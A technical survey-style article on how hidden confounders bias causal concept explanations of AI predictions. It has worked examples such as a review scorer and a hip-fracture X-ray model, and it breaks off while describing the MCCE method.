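# Hidden Confounders in Causal Explanations of AI Predictions

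## Causal effects as explanations, and what a hidden confounder does to them

A causal explanation of an AI prediction gives the amount a trained model's output would change if one property of the input changed and everything else stayed the same. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable to the people who use the models or are affected by the decisions. The trained model is called the explained model, written f, and may be a classifier that sorts photographs, a language model that screens CVs, or a program that predicts a restaurant review's rating from its text. The property is called a concept and can be anything about the input that people can name, such as the tone of a review, the wing shape of a bird or the gender of a job applicant.

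Researchers often have to estimate these effects from recorded data. An unrecorded variable can bias the estimate if it influences both the concept and the output or links the two through a common cause. Statisticians call such a variable a hidden confounder.

A local explanation concerns one input, for example why a particular applicant got a low score, while a global explanation concerns the whole population of inputs. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) checks local explanations against the causal effect for the single input and global explanations against the average causal effect.

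The most direct way to find such an effect is to change the input and observe how the output changes. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a method that does this for image classifiers by removing one concept at a time from a picture and recording how the class scores change, without access to the classifier's weights. Removing a dog from a photograph is feasible, but it is harder to remove "good service" from a restaurant review while leaving the rest of what the diner would have written. Many methods therefore use unedited inputs, together with concept labels and the outputs of f. These methods are the most exposed to confounding.

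### Why a correlation is a poor explanation

Suppose that the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in a collection of street photographs. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to distinguish a concept's effect on a prediction from its correlation with that prediction, which are often confused in explanations. A good classifier may detect bicycles from the bicycles alone, so its "bicycle" score hardly changes when the cars are edited out. Photographs with cars will still get high bicycle scores on average, because most of them contain bicycles. An explanation based on that average would wrongly list cars among the reasons for the prediction.

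The same researchers produced the effect in a small experiment. They generated images of a single horizontal or vertical bar and trained a network to tell the two apart. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red, compared with 10% of the vertical ones. Because they controlled the images, they could recolour each bar without changing its position or width. The network's answer stayed the same, so colour had no effect. TCAV is a widely used method that scores a concept by how sensitive the output is to a direction in the network's internal representation. It still gave colour a score of 1.0 on this dataset, compared with zero on a balanced dataset where colour and orientation were unrelated.

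Such mistakes can mislead people who audit or certify AI systems. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical classifier that rates the sentiment of news articles. Articles that mention a certain politician tend to get negative ratings, so an auditor concludes that the classifier has a political bias. But writers who dislike the politician also choose harsh adjectives, and those adjectives alone may explain the ratings. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Shah, 2026) raises the same concern about certifying autonomous systems, where a concept explanation can look right even though the concept was neither necessary nor sufficient for the output.

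### Interventions and causal graphs

We need a notation that distinguishes changing a variable from observing it to say precisely what the auditor got wrong. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a structural causal model as a kind of computer program in which each line sets one variable from earlier variables and random noise. In the book's toy example, half the population exercises. Those who exercise are never overweight and never get heart disease. Among the rest, each condition occurs with probability 1/3, independently of the other. The overall rate of heart disease is therefore 1/6, but the rate among overweight people is 1/3 because none of them exercise.

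If we rewrite the line for weight so that everybody is overweight and run the program again, the probability of heart disease stays at 1/6, because no other line depends on weight. This change is an intervention, written do(C = c), which sets the variable C to the value c from outside instead of selecting the cases that already have that value. The probability of heart disease is 1/3 given "overweight" but 1/6 given do("overweight").

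A causal graph is a drawing of such a program, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly helps to set. Exercise has arrows to both weight and heart disease, which makes it a common cause, or confounder, of the two. Some confounders are hard to record. *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Lee, Ajaykumar and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial for robotics researchers, describes a household robot that follows its owner around if the owner opts in. Owners who trust robots are more likely both to opt in and to engage with the robot whatever it does. No instrument measures trust directly, so the company has at best a survey answer as a proxy.

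A mediator, unlike a confounder, lies on the causal path from one variable to another. Hardt and Recht give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, although four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. On one plausible causal graph, gender influenced the choice of department, and the department influenced admission. Comparing men and women within departments then leaves out the effect of gender through choice of department. The analyst may want to exclude that effect, but it may also be what they are trying to measure.

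Comparison within groups is the standard remedy for a recorded confounder, and it goes by the name of adjustment. The analyst compares cases that share the same value z of the confounder Z, and then averages the results over how common each value is:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, Z=z]\; P(Z=z)$$

The formula holds if Z accounts for all the confounding between X and Y. Adjusting for every variable in the dataset removes mediated effects and can also create associations between unrelated variables. For example, if either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put a person in hospital, then hospital patients with one disease are less likely to have the other, because the analyst has selected on a common effect of both. Choosing what to adjust for therefore requires a causal graph, which has to come partly from outside the data.

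In the causal graph for an explained model, concepts have arrows into the input (a good meal leads the diner to write a certain sentence), and the input has an arrow into the output of f. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the last arrow is a known mechanism, since anybody with access to f can run it. The process that turns concepts into a photograph or a text is usually unknown, and so are the common causes that make concepts occur together. Adjusting for the input would not solve this problem, because the input mediates every concept's effect on the output, and fixing the input fixes the output too.

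### The causal concept effect and its error

Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect, or CaCE, as the average change in the output of f when an intervention moves a concept C from the value c to the value c′:

$$\text{CaCE}_f(C, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)]$$

In medicine the same quantity is the average treatment effect, with the concept in the place of the drug and the model's output in the place of the patient's recovery. The version for a single input x, the individual causal concept effect or ICaCE, keeps fixed the circumstances u from which x arose:

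$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c'),\, U=u] - f(x)$$

For a review, u stands for the diner and the visit. The expectation is still needed because the same diner could have described the altered visit in more than one way.

The definitions leave open whether changing one concept also changes the concepts it influences. In the model of Goyal and colleagues, an intervention changes one concept and leaves all the others untouched. They note that this assumption fails when, for example, two concepts exclude each other. Toker and colleagues let any concepts influenced by the altered one change as well before the new text is generated. The two conventions agree when the concept does not influence other concepts. Otherwise, the first gives only the part of the effect that does not run through other concepts, and the second gives the total effect.

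The output of f is often a list of class probabilities, so the effect is a list of changes, one for each class. If an intervention moves the probabilities of three classes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3). Feder and colleagues add up the absolute values, here 0.6, which gives the size of the change but not its direction.

On this view, an explanation method is a procedure for estimating these quantities, so one can score it like any other estimator. Scoring requires reference effects, which researchers compute by running f on two inputs that differ by a known intervention and subtracting one output from the other. In *CEBaB*, a benchmark of edited restaurant reviews, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) averaged the distance between the reference effect and the effect that the method reports. They called this average ICaCE-Error; a plainer term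 is effect error.

$$\text{effect error} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \text{Dist}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; \text{reported effect for } x\big)$$

D is the set of pairs (x, x′), where x′ is the altered version of x. The distance can reflect the direction of the effect, its size, or both. Toker and colleagues compute one distance of each type and report the mean of the three.

### A review scorer with one missing label

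Suppose the model being explained scores restaurant reviews as A + 2B, where A = 1 if the review describes good food, B = 1 if it describes good service, and each is 0 otherwise. A restaurant's overall quality influences both its food and its service, so A and B are correlated: B = 1 in 80% of the reviews with A = 1 and in 20% of those with A = 0. If half of all reviews describe good food, a thousand reviews break down as follows.

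| Food (A) | Service (B) | Reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The true effect of good food on the score is 1, both for every individual input and on average. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the score from 2 to 3 in a review with good service, and from 0 to 1 in one with bad service.

An analyst who has labels for food but not for service might compare the average scores of reviews with good food and reviews with bad food. Goyal and colleagues call this method ConExp, for conditional expectation, and its formula is the one for CaCE without the do-operators. Reviews with good food average (400 × 3 + 100 × 1) / 500 = 2.6, and those with bad food average (100 × 2 + 400 × 0) / 500 = 0.4. The difference is 2.2, more than double the true effect. If distance is the absolute difference, the effect error is 1.2.

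If the analyst has the labels for B, adjusting for B corrects the estimate. Among reviews with good service, the difference between good and bad food is 3 − 2 = 1, and among those with bad service, it is 1 − 0 = 1. Half of the reviews fall in each group, so the adjusted effect is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

This calculation did not use restaurant quality, the common cause. The misleading link between food and score runs from food back to quality, then to service, then to the score, so holding service fixed blocks it. Hardt and Recht give the general rule, known as the backdoor criterion, that it is enough to block every such non-causal path somewhere, not necessarily at the common cause. The adjustment also relied on the 200 reviews in which food and service disagree. If they always agreed, no service group would contain both kinds of food to compare.

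### The omitted variable formula

The 1.2 has a simple origin. Write out the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A+2B \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[A+2B \mid A=0] = 1 + 2 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 1 + 1.2$$

The first term is the effect of food. The second is the effect of the missing concept on the score, 2, times the difference in how often that concept occurs in the two groups, 0.6. For any scorer of the form αA + βB the same steps give

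$$\text{bias} = \beta \times \delta, \qquad \delta = \mathbb{E}[B \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[B \mid A=0]$$

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, offer a mnemonic for the product, the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". The imbalance is the difference in the confounder, B, between cases that differ in the supposed cause, A, whatever produced that difference. Cinelli and Hazlett warn against reading it as the effect of B on A.

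If either factor is zero, the bias disappears. The food labels alone would be enough to explain a scorer that gave no weight to service, however closely food and service were related, or the present scorer if food and service were unrelated. The bias can also be negative. Suppose restaurants with good kitchens spent less on waiters, so that 20% of the reviews with good food had good service, compared with 80% of the others. The comparison would then give 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and good food would seem to lower the score.

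The formula also accounts for a result from Goyal and colleagues. In one of their bar datasets, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The true effect of colour on the trained network was 0.00, but the comparison of averages gave 0.21. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, a difference of 0.2. The output of a network that classifies by orientation changes by about 1 between the two orientations, so the formula gives about 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, close to the measured 0.21. With a 99-to-1 split, the network did come to depend on colour, but confounding inflated the true effect of 0.58 to 1.00 in the comparison of averages.

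Econometricians call this result omitted-variable bias, and statisticians call it Cochran's formula. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the statistician David Cox credited it to a 1938 paper by Cochran, who himself credited Fisher. The textbook derives it for linear regression with any number of recorded variables, where the bias depends on the imbalance that remains after adjusting for those variables. If the analyst of the reviews had the price level of each restaurant, and adjusting for it cut the gap in service from 0.6 to 0.3, the bias would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Few explained models are linear in their concepts, but *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the result to non-linear models. The bias is still a product, with one factor for the confounder's relationship to the outcome and another for its relationship to the supposed cause.

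### Identification, and why more reviews do not help

With a thousand reviews, the comparison of averages has a standard error of about 0.05, and the usual 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 2.3. With a million reviews, the interval runs from 2.197 to 2.203. The extra data make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias from the hidden confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett call robustness to confounding "an identification problem, impervious to sample size considerations".

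A quantity is identified if an analyst could learn it from unlimited data, given the assumptions made. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) defines a quantity as identified if any two complete descriptions of the world that the assumptions allow, and that would generate the same observed data, always agree on it. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which an effect is identifiable exactly when it can be written as a function of the observed distribution alone. The adjustment formula is such a function if Z is in the data.

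The review scorer fails the test when service has no label. In the world described so far, restaurant quality affects both food and service, and the effect of food is 1. In another possible world, good food itself raises the probability of good service from 20% to 80%, perhaps because waiters take pride in a good kitchen. The analyst would see the same food labels and scores in the same proportions, but service would now be a mediator. The total effect of food, including its effect through service, would be 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. The simple comparison would correctly give this total, because the 1.2 that was bias in the first world would be part of the effect in the second.

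Labels for B alone would not be enough to distinguish these worlds, since the table of a thousand reviews is identical in both. If we also assume that food does not influence service, the labels give an effect of 1. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) makes the general point that whether an effect is identified depends on the exact target, the variables in the data, and the assumptions. The data can also narrow an effect to a range without determining a single value. For example, an analyst without service labels who can argue that the bias is between 0 and 1.2 may conclude that the effect of food is between 1 and 2.2.

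Arguments of that kind have to come from knowledge of restaurants and reviewers. Even with service labelled, a third concept such as ambiance might influence the score and tend to accompany good food. Scores would then vary among reviews with the same food and service, but that variation would not show whether ambiance was linked to food. Goyal and colleagues accept that no statistical test can establish the absence of hidden confounding, and they propose partial checks on their own method. In one check, they gave images of digits a dummy concept, assigned by coin toss, whose effect should be zero, and their estimate was 0.003. They note that passing does not prove an estimate correct. The check is even weaker as a test for hidden confounding, because a coin toss has no common cause with anything, so the naive comparison of averages would pass it too.

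## Which explanation questions a hidden confounder can distort

No statistical test can rule out a hidden confounder, but some questions about a model have the same answer whether or not one exists. Suppose a hospital uses a model to score fracture risk from hip X-rays. A doctor who asks why a score is high might mean any of four things.

| Question | Example | Can a hidden confounder distort the answer? |
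|---|---|---|
| How does the output depend on the model's own inputs? | Would the score change if these pixels were darker? | No, if the analyst has all the inputs and can run the model |
| How does a concept affect the output? | Would the score change if the same hip had been on a different scanner? | Yes, if the estimate comes from unedited X-rays |
| What causes the real outcome? | Do falls cause hip fractures? | Yes |
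| How do training data or training choices affect the model? | Would the score change if all the training images came from one scanner? | Yes, unless somebody sets the training conditions independently and retrains |

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, recommends deciding whether a question is about the causal model of the world or that of the trained system. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, while a question about feature weights is about the trained system.

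### Setting the model's own inputs

A trained model is a fixed function that anyone with access can run on any input. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) applied this fact to a dispute about feature attribution, the practice of dividing a prediction among the input features. Many attribution methods drop some features and average the output over their possible values. The dispute was about whether to draw these values from those that usually accompany the remaining features or from the whole population.

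Their example is a model that ignores one of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1, they are always equal in the data, and each value occurs half the time, so the average output is 1/2. Take the case x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ask what the ignored input x₂ contributes. We keep x₂ = 1 and fill in x₁ by each rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_1, 1) \mid X_2 = 1] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(X_1, 1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

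The conditional average on the left is 1/2 higher than the average output, so x₂ gets credit for a prediction it did not affect. The population average on the right gives x₂ no credit. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features. For x₂, the Shapley value is 1/4 under the conditional rule and 0 under the population rule. The conditional rule makes the same mistake as listing cars among the reasons for a "bicycle" prediction.

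Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as causes of the output and show that the population average is the effect of an intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_R)]$$

T is the set of inputs that the analyst fixes, and R is the rest, which keep their usual joint distribution. Something may well have made x₁ and x₂ equal, and it may be unrecorded. This does not distort the explanation, because a common cause of the inputs can affect the output only through the inputs, all of which the analyst has.

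Adjustment would need cases where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the data contain none, but the analyst can still run f on the input (1, 0). Models that used only x₁, only x₂, or the average of the two would give identical outputs on every recorded case. On (1, 0), they would return 1, 0, and 1/2 respectively.

The researchers also tested the two rules on linear models, where the correct attribution follows from the coefficients. In one test, they used 10,299 records from smartphone sensors, whose readings share a common cause, the wearer's activity. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Across these runs, the population average gave more accurate attributions than the conditional average.

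These answers are about the values fed into f, which Janzing and colleagues distinguish from the true features of the object or person. The difference matters to a rejected loan applicant who asks what to change. Typing a higher income into the form is an intervention on an input, and running f gives its exact effect. Earning a higher income might also change the applicant's debts or job title, and predicting those changes requires a causal model of the applicant's life.

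### Concepts that are not inputs

The review scorer A + 2B took text as input, and the analyst had only food labels for that text. The scorer would have been easy to explain if its inputs had been two tick boxes, one for food (A) and one for service (B). The analyst could then have ticked the food box and seen the score rise by 1 every time, without considering service.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, describe the same situation for images. A classifier computes its output from pixels, while concepts such as wing colour in a bird photograph or fluid around the lungs in a chest X-ray exist only as annotations. They assume that some function of a list of concepts approximates the output, and that the annotators recorded only part of the list. An unrecorded concept can then distort the estimate for a recorded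 one, as service did for food.

Access to f does not solve this problem, because nobody knows exactly which pixels to alter to change the wing colour and nothing else. Researchers who can edit the wing colour are again setting inputs themselves, and their main worry is then off-target changes, which are unintended changes the edit makes to the input.

The output of f depends only on its input, apart from any randomness in f itself, so a hidden confounder can bias the estimate of a concept's effect on f only if it leaves some trace in the text or image. In the restaurant example, service had no label, but the diners had written about it. Medical studies differ because a patient's recovery can depend on things that appear nowhere in the records.

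### Causes of the real outcome

People often read an explanation of a model as a finding about the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists statements from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

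Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when the step from model to world is valid. They start from the average model intervention effect, or AMIE, which is the average change in the predicted probability when the analyst switches one feature from 0 to 1 and leaves the other features, x′, as they are:

$$\text{AMIE}(X_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[P(y \mid X_i = 1, x') - P(y \mid X_i = 0, x')\big]$$

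A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if we raise the sales figure. Cheng and colleagues call this effect "inherently association", whereas Janzing and colleagues consider setting an input a causal intervention. Both are right, but about different outcomes, because the sales figure causes the model's prediction while ice cream does not cause drowning.

Their basic theorem assumes that there are no hidden variables, that no feature is an effect of the outcome, that the independencies in the data match the causal graph exactly, and that f reproduces the true conditional probabilities. Then a feature has a non-zero AMIE if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. Once we fix all the direct causes, the other features carry no information about the outcome. If the drowning model also had the temperature and the number of swimmers, the effect of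 ice cream sales would be zero.

With hidden variables, the result depends on how an unrecorded direct cause is connected to the recorded features. The paper distinguishes three kinds, which a model that predicts lung cancer can illustrate:

- An unrecorded cause with a recorded parent. Smoking is in the data and acts through tar in the lungs, which nobody measured. Cheng and colleagues call smoking an activator of the hidden cause.
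- An unrecorded cause with a recorded effect. Smoking is missing from the data, but the yellow stains that it leaves on the fingers are there. The stains are a proxy.
- A standalone unrecorded cause, such as radon gas in the home, with no recorded parent or effect.

If there are no standalone causes and the other conditions hold, every recorded direct cause, activator and proxy has a non-zero AMIE. The theorem is weaker than it may sound because it counts proxies as successes. Smoking is a hidden confounder because it causes both the stains and the cancer. Washing off the stains, which are a proxy, would lower the model's prediction but not the patient's risk. For an activator, the causal reading is correct, since giving up smoking would lower the risk. We cannot distinguish a proxy from an activator by the AMIE alone.

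Other features can get a non-zero AMIE too. Suppose cooking with turmeric also stains the fingers, and people who cook with it smoke as often as anybody else. Among people with stained fingers, those who cook with turmeric are less likely to be smokers, because the turmeric already accounts for the stains. An accurate model with both features will therefore treat turmeric as protective. Cheng and colleagues propose checking for this error with an independence test, which works here because turmeric is unrelated to cancer in the population as a whole. The test would fail if the stains themselves caused cancer. Turmeric would then be an indirect cause, associated with cancer in the whole population, and would wrongly stay on the list of direct causes.

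The researchers ran simulations on random causal graphs with logistic regression and random forests. They report the "consistency" between the true causes and the features with non-zero effects. It was close to 100% without hidden variables, and between 84% and 99% when the hidden causes had activators or proxies, which count as correct here. These figures are hard to interpret because the printed formula divides the union of the two sets by the number of true causes, which could never give less than 100%. The figures are presumably the share of true causes that the method found, which does not account for false positives, the error that hidden variables should add. In a separate count, they found between 2 and 10 instances of the undetectable error in 100 random graphs.

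With six standalone causes, consistency fell to between 69% and 74%. The paper's conclusion that a causal reading is impossible in such cases seems too strict. If radon is unrelated to every recorded feature, its imbalance is zero, so it creates no bias under the omitted variable formula. It does make the outcome harder to predict. Model accuracy in these simulations fell to between 63% and 68%, which may explain much of the decline in consistency.

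Another experiment used simulated insurance data in which the direct causes of a repair cost were damage to the car, its value and theft. Logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate, but they used the features differently. The six features with the largest effects in the logistic regression all described direct causes, while the top six for the random forest included accident severity and the cost to the other car, which were not direct causes. An accurate description of the random forest would therefore have been a poor guide to what drives repair costs.

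*FADO* (2026) presents a method for estimating causal effects in the world directly, without needing a model to explain. A network is trained on many small simulated datasets with known causal effects to predict those effects from the data. Its estimates therefore depend on how closely the simulations resemble the real world.

### Training data and training choices

In the remaining question, f itself is the outcome. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied whether language models complete factual prompts with words that often occurred together in training. Given "Barack Obama was born in", a model might output Chicago just because many training sentences mention both Obama and Chicago. The classic test would be to change the training text, retrain the model and compare the results. The researchers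 considered this highly impractical, so they drew a causal graph and estimated the effects from existing models by adjustment and by matching similar cases.

They examined 32 models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families, whose training text they could search. For BERT-base, being the word that occurred most often with the subject raised a candidate's chance of being the answer by 18.5 percentage points. Occurring most often with the sentence pattern, whatever the subject, raised it by 12.4 points, and having appeared in that exact sentence raised it by only 3.0 points. RoBERTa, which they retrained on the same text as BERT, depended more on the pattern (16.6 points) than on the subject (5.8 points).

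The accuracy of the estimates depends on the accuracy of the graph. Elazar and colleagues write that "unobserved confounding is the Achilles heel of most non-experimental studies", including theirs, and they leave measuring how much it could matter to future work. One possible confounder is text that connects a pair of words across sentences, since they counted a pair only when both words appeared in the same sentence. If a city played a large part in somebody's life, the same-sentence count would be high, but so would the amount of uncounted text connecting the two across sentences, which could also influence the answer.

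As a control, the analysis was repeated on models with random weights. Most effects were close to zero, although those for the sentence pattern ranged from −3.5 to 3.6 points. This supports the view that the effects come from training, but it can't rule out a confounder in the training text, which wouldn't affect an untrained model either.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) did carry out the intervention in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, using artificial languages small enough for repeated training. Random machines called probabilistic automata generated the strings. One machine produced either strings of a's or strings with an odd number of b's, and a single setting controlled how often each type appeared. Changing this setting also changed the typical length of the strings. If a network did badly on the odd-number strings when they were rare, the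 cause could be their rarity, the change in length or the difficulty of the task.

The researchers compared two designs. In one, they generated many training sets and recorded how often a feature of interest happened to occur. In the other, they forced the sampling to produce an exact count of the feature while leaving the mix of automata unchanged. The two designs gave different learning curves in all three settings. In the setting with many different automata, the correlational trend even inverted, because the automata that rarely produced a feature also differed in structure. The researchers knew the confounder because they had built the automata, but nobody has a comparable description of the process that generated web text.

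Random assignment is another way to avoid the problem. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) studied 30,000 small image classifiers from a public "model zoo". The classifiers differed in their hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. The study compared how these settings affected the predictions with how they affected saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. If a map explains the prediction, the settings should affect the map mainly through the prediction. In the best-performing networks, more of the settings' effect on the map bypassed the prediction.

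The analysis assumes that no unobserved factor influences both the settings and the results. This is reasonable for this zoo, because its creators drew each setting independently at random. It would be much riskier for models tuned by engineers, since a skilled team might choose both better settings and cleaner data. Karimi and colleagues note that settings become dependent on one another when designers select them for good performance, just as two unrelated diseases become associated among hospital patients. Their own main result may have a similar problem, because they sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy, which the settings affect, so the settings may no longer be independent within each group.

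The effect of even a deliberate change to the training data can be hard to interpret. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) gives the example of filters for toxic text, which may also remove a disproportionate amount of writing in dialect. Comparing models trained with and without the filter would measure the combined effect of removing toxic text and removing dialect.

### A learned shortcut and a confounded explanation

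Confounding in the training data can also shape how f makes predictions. *Feature salience* (2026) describes how a model may learn a shortcut when a feature and the target are both effects of an unobserved common cause. Training for accuracy rewards the model for using the feature, whether or not the feature has any causal connection to the target. A good explanation should show that the model relies on the feature.

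*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen. The researchers collected 23,602 X-rays, 3% of them with a fracture, from 9,024 patients of a New York hospital system. They extracted image features from each X-ray using a network already trained on everyday photographs, then fitted a classifier to those features. They also had 5 patient variables, such as age and recent falls, and 14 variables about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

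The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with a fracture above a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC for fractures was 0.78. The same image features identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and priority orders with an AUC of 0.79. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

To find out what the fracture score depended on, the researchers built test sets that contained the same 207 fracture images and differed only in the fracture-free images used for comparison.

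| How they chose the fracture-free images | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the 95% confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than guessing. This is probably because hospitals treat patients differently depending on how ill they seem. Suspecting a fracture affects where and how urgently a patient gets an X-ray, and those circumstances leave traces in the image.

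"The score depends heavily on patient and hospital variables" is therefore a correct explanation of this model. The confounding arose in the hospital, before training, and the model learned from it. An auditor might compare the average scores of X-rays with and without fractures, find a clear difference, and report that the model detects fractures. That explanation would be confounded, because scanners and priorities differ between the two groups. A better estimate of what the present model does would correct the explanation, but removing a shortcut would take a different model or different training data.

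The study's figures could mislead in this way. Some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may reflect the model's reliance on the scanner, rather than on the patient variables that this step added (body weight, pain and falls). Badgeley and colleagues point out that matching on symptoms also evened out the odds of a fracture between the two most common scanners.

They repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had trained in Australia on about twice as many images. That model first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Fewer variables were available for matching, so the model could still have relied on a variable that nobody recorded. But that variable could account for an AUC of 0.99 only if it separated patients with and without fractures almost perfectly.

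## Reconstructing the missing concept from the data

Badgeley and colleagues could match X-rays only on variables the hospital had recorded. Similarly, someone analysing concepts can adjust only for the ones annotators labelled. Some researchers have tried to recover the missing concept, or a stand-in for it, from the available data. Knowing how much an analyst can learn from the labelled concepts alone helps in judging whether these attempts succeed.

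### Controlling for the labelled concepts

The S-Learner comes from research on treatment effects and was among the best performers in the original CEBaB tests. The analyst fits a single regression that predicts the output of f from the concept labels, then explains an input by switching one label and reading off the new prediction. This method adjusts for every labeled concept but no others. With labels for food (A) and service (B), the regression recovers the review scorer A + 2B exactly, and the estimated effect of good food is 1. With food labels only, the best fit is 0.4 + 2.2A, so the estimated average effect is 2.2, the same as in the naive comparison of averages.

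Feder and colleagues proposed a different approach in CausaLM, which leaves the text alone and alters the model's internal representation of it. They start from BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers on which engineers can train a classifier. They then train a copy of BERT further on four tasks at once. Two are its usual tasks, filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The third is to predict a control concept that the researchers want to preserve. The last is to predict the concept under study, but its error enters the total with a minus sign:

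$$L = L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{next sentence}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{studied}}$$

Each L is the error on one task, and λ sets the strength of the last term. A small classifier learns to detect the studied concept from the representation, while the training adjusts BERT to make that classifier fail. This largely removes the concept from the representation. The researchers train the task classifier once on the original representation and once on the altered one. They estimate the concept's effect as the average absolute difference between the two sets of outputs.

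The review scorer shows why the control task matters. Food and service agree in 80% of the reviews, so a representation that keeps service lets a classifier guess food correctly 80% of the time. Training the representation to forget food therefore also pushes it to forget service. The control task counteracts this, but it needs service labels. Without them, no term in the formula preserves service, and CausaLM may attribute part of service's effect to food.

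To test the method, Feder and colleagues generated 33,738 sentences from templates and trained classifiers to recognise the mood of the person described. They obtained reference effects by swapping names and pronouns. When they studied gender, race was the control concept, and vice versa. In the skewed datasets, the studied concept correlated with the mood label.

| Concept and training data | Reference effect | CausaLM | Nullspace projection | Comparison of averages |
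|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender, strongly skewed | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race, strongly skewed | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

Nullspace projection also removes a concept from the representation, but it has no control task. Feder and colleagues suggest this may be why it overestimates the effects so much. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the table does not show how much the control task contributes.

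CausaLM had favourable conditions here because the researchers had built the sentences to have no further confounders. They do not claim the same for their experiments on real product and film reviews. In one of these, they estimated the effect of a film-related topic on a sentiment classifier, first with one control topic and then with two. The second control lowered the estimate from 0.207 to 0.190 in balanced data and from 0.260 to 0.247 in mildly skewed data, but left it almost unchanged in strongly skewed data (0.605 and 0.607). They attributed the decreases to confounding that the single control had missed. They had no reference effects for topics to compare these estimates with, so it is unclear how much confounding remained.

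Feder and colleagues also propose testing whether a classifier can still predict the control concept from the altered representation, a check that needs no reference effects. In their experiments, the classifier's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. The check requires a labeled concept, and they acknowledge that their training may have damaged concepts they did not test.

### Pseudo-concepts from the text

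A concept without a label may still be present in the text. The Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (*MCCE*; Gao and Chen, 2024) uses this to compensate for missing labels in four steps.

1. Encode the inputs. A language model turns each of the n inputs into j numbers, which gives a table H with n rows and j columns.
2. Project out the recorded concepts. For each column of H, predict the values from the recorded concepts by linear regression and keep only the residuals, the part that the regression cannot predict. Gao and Chen call the resulting columns pseudo-concepts.
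3. Fit a linear model that predicts the output of f from the recorded concepts and the pseudo-concepts together.
4. To explain an input, switch the label of one recorded concept, compute the new prediction, and subtract the actual output of f.

If C is the table of recorded concepts, the second step is

$$S = (I - P)H, \qquad P = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

The matrix P projects onto all linear combinations of the recorded concepts, and S holds the pseudo-concepts. The pseudo-concepts are orthogonal to the recorded concepts ($C^\top S = 0$). Gao and Chen want this so that the pseudo-concepts add only information that the labels lack. They assume that f is linear in the complete list of concepts, and they choose the number of pseudo-concepts by trial. With three recorded concepts coded as nine columns, nine or twelve pseudo-concepts worked best.

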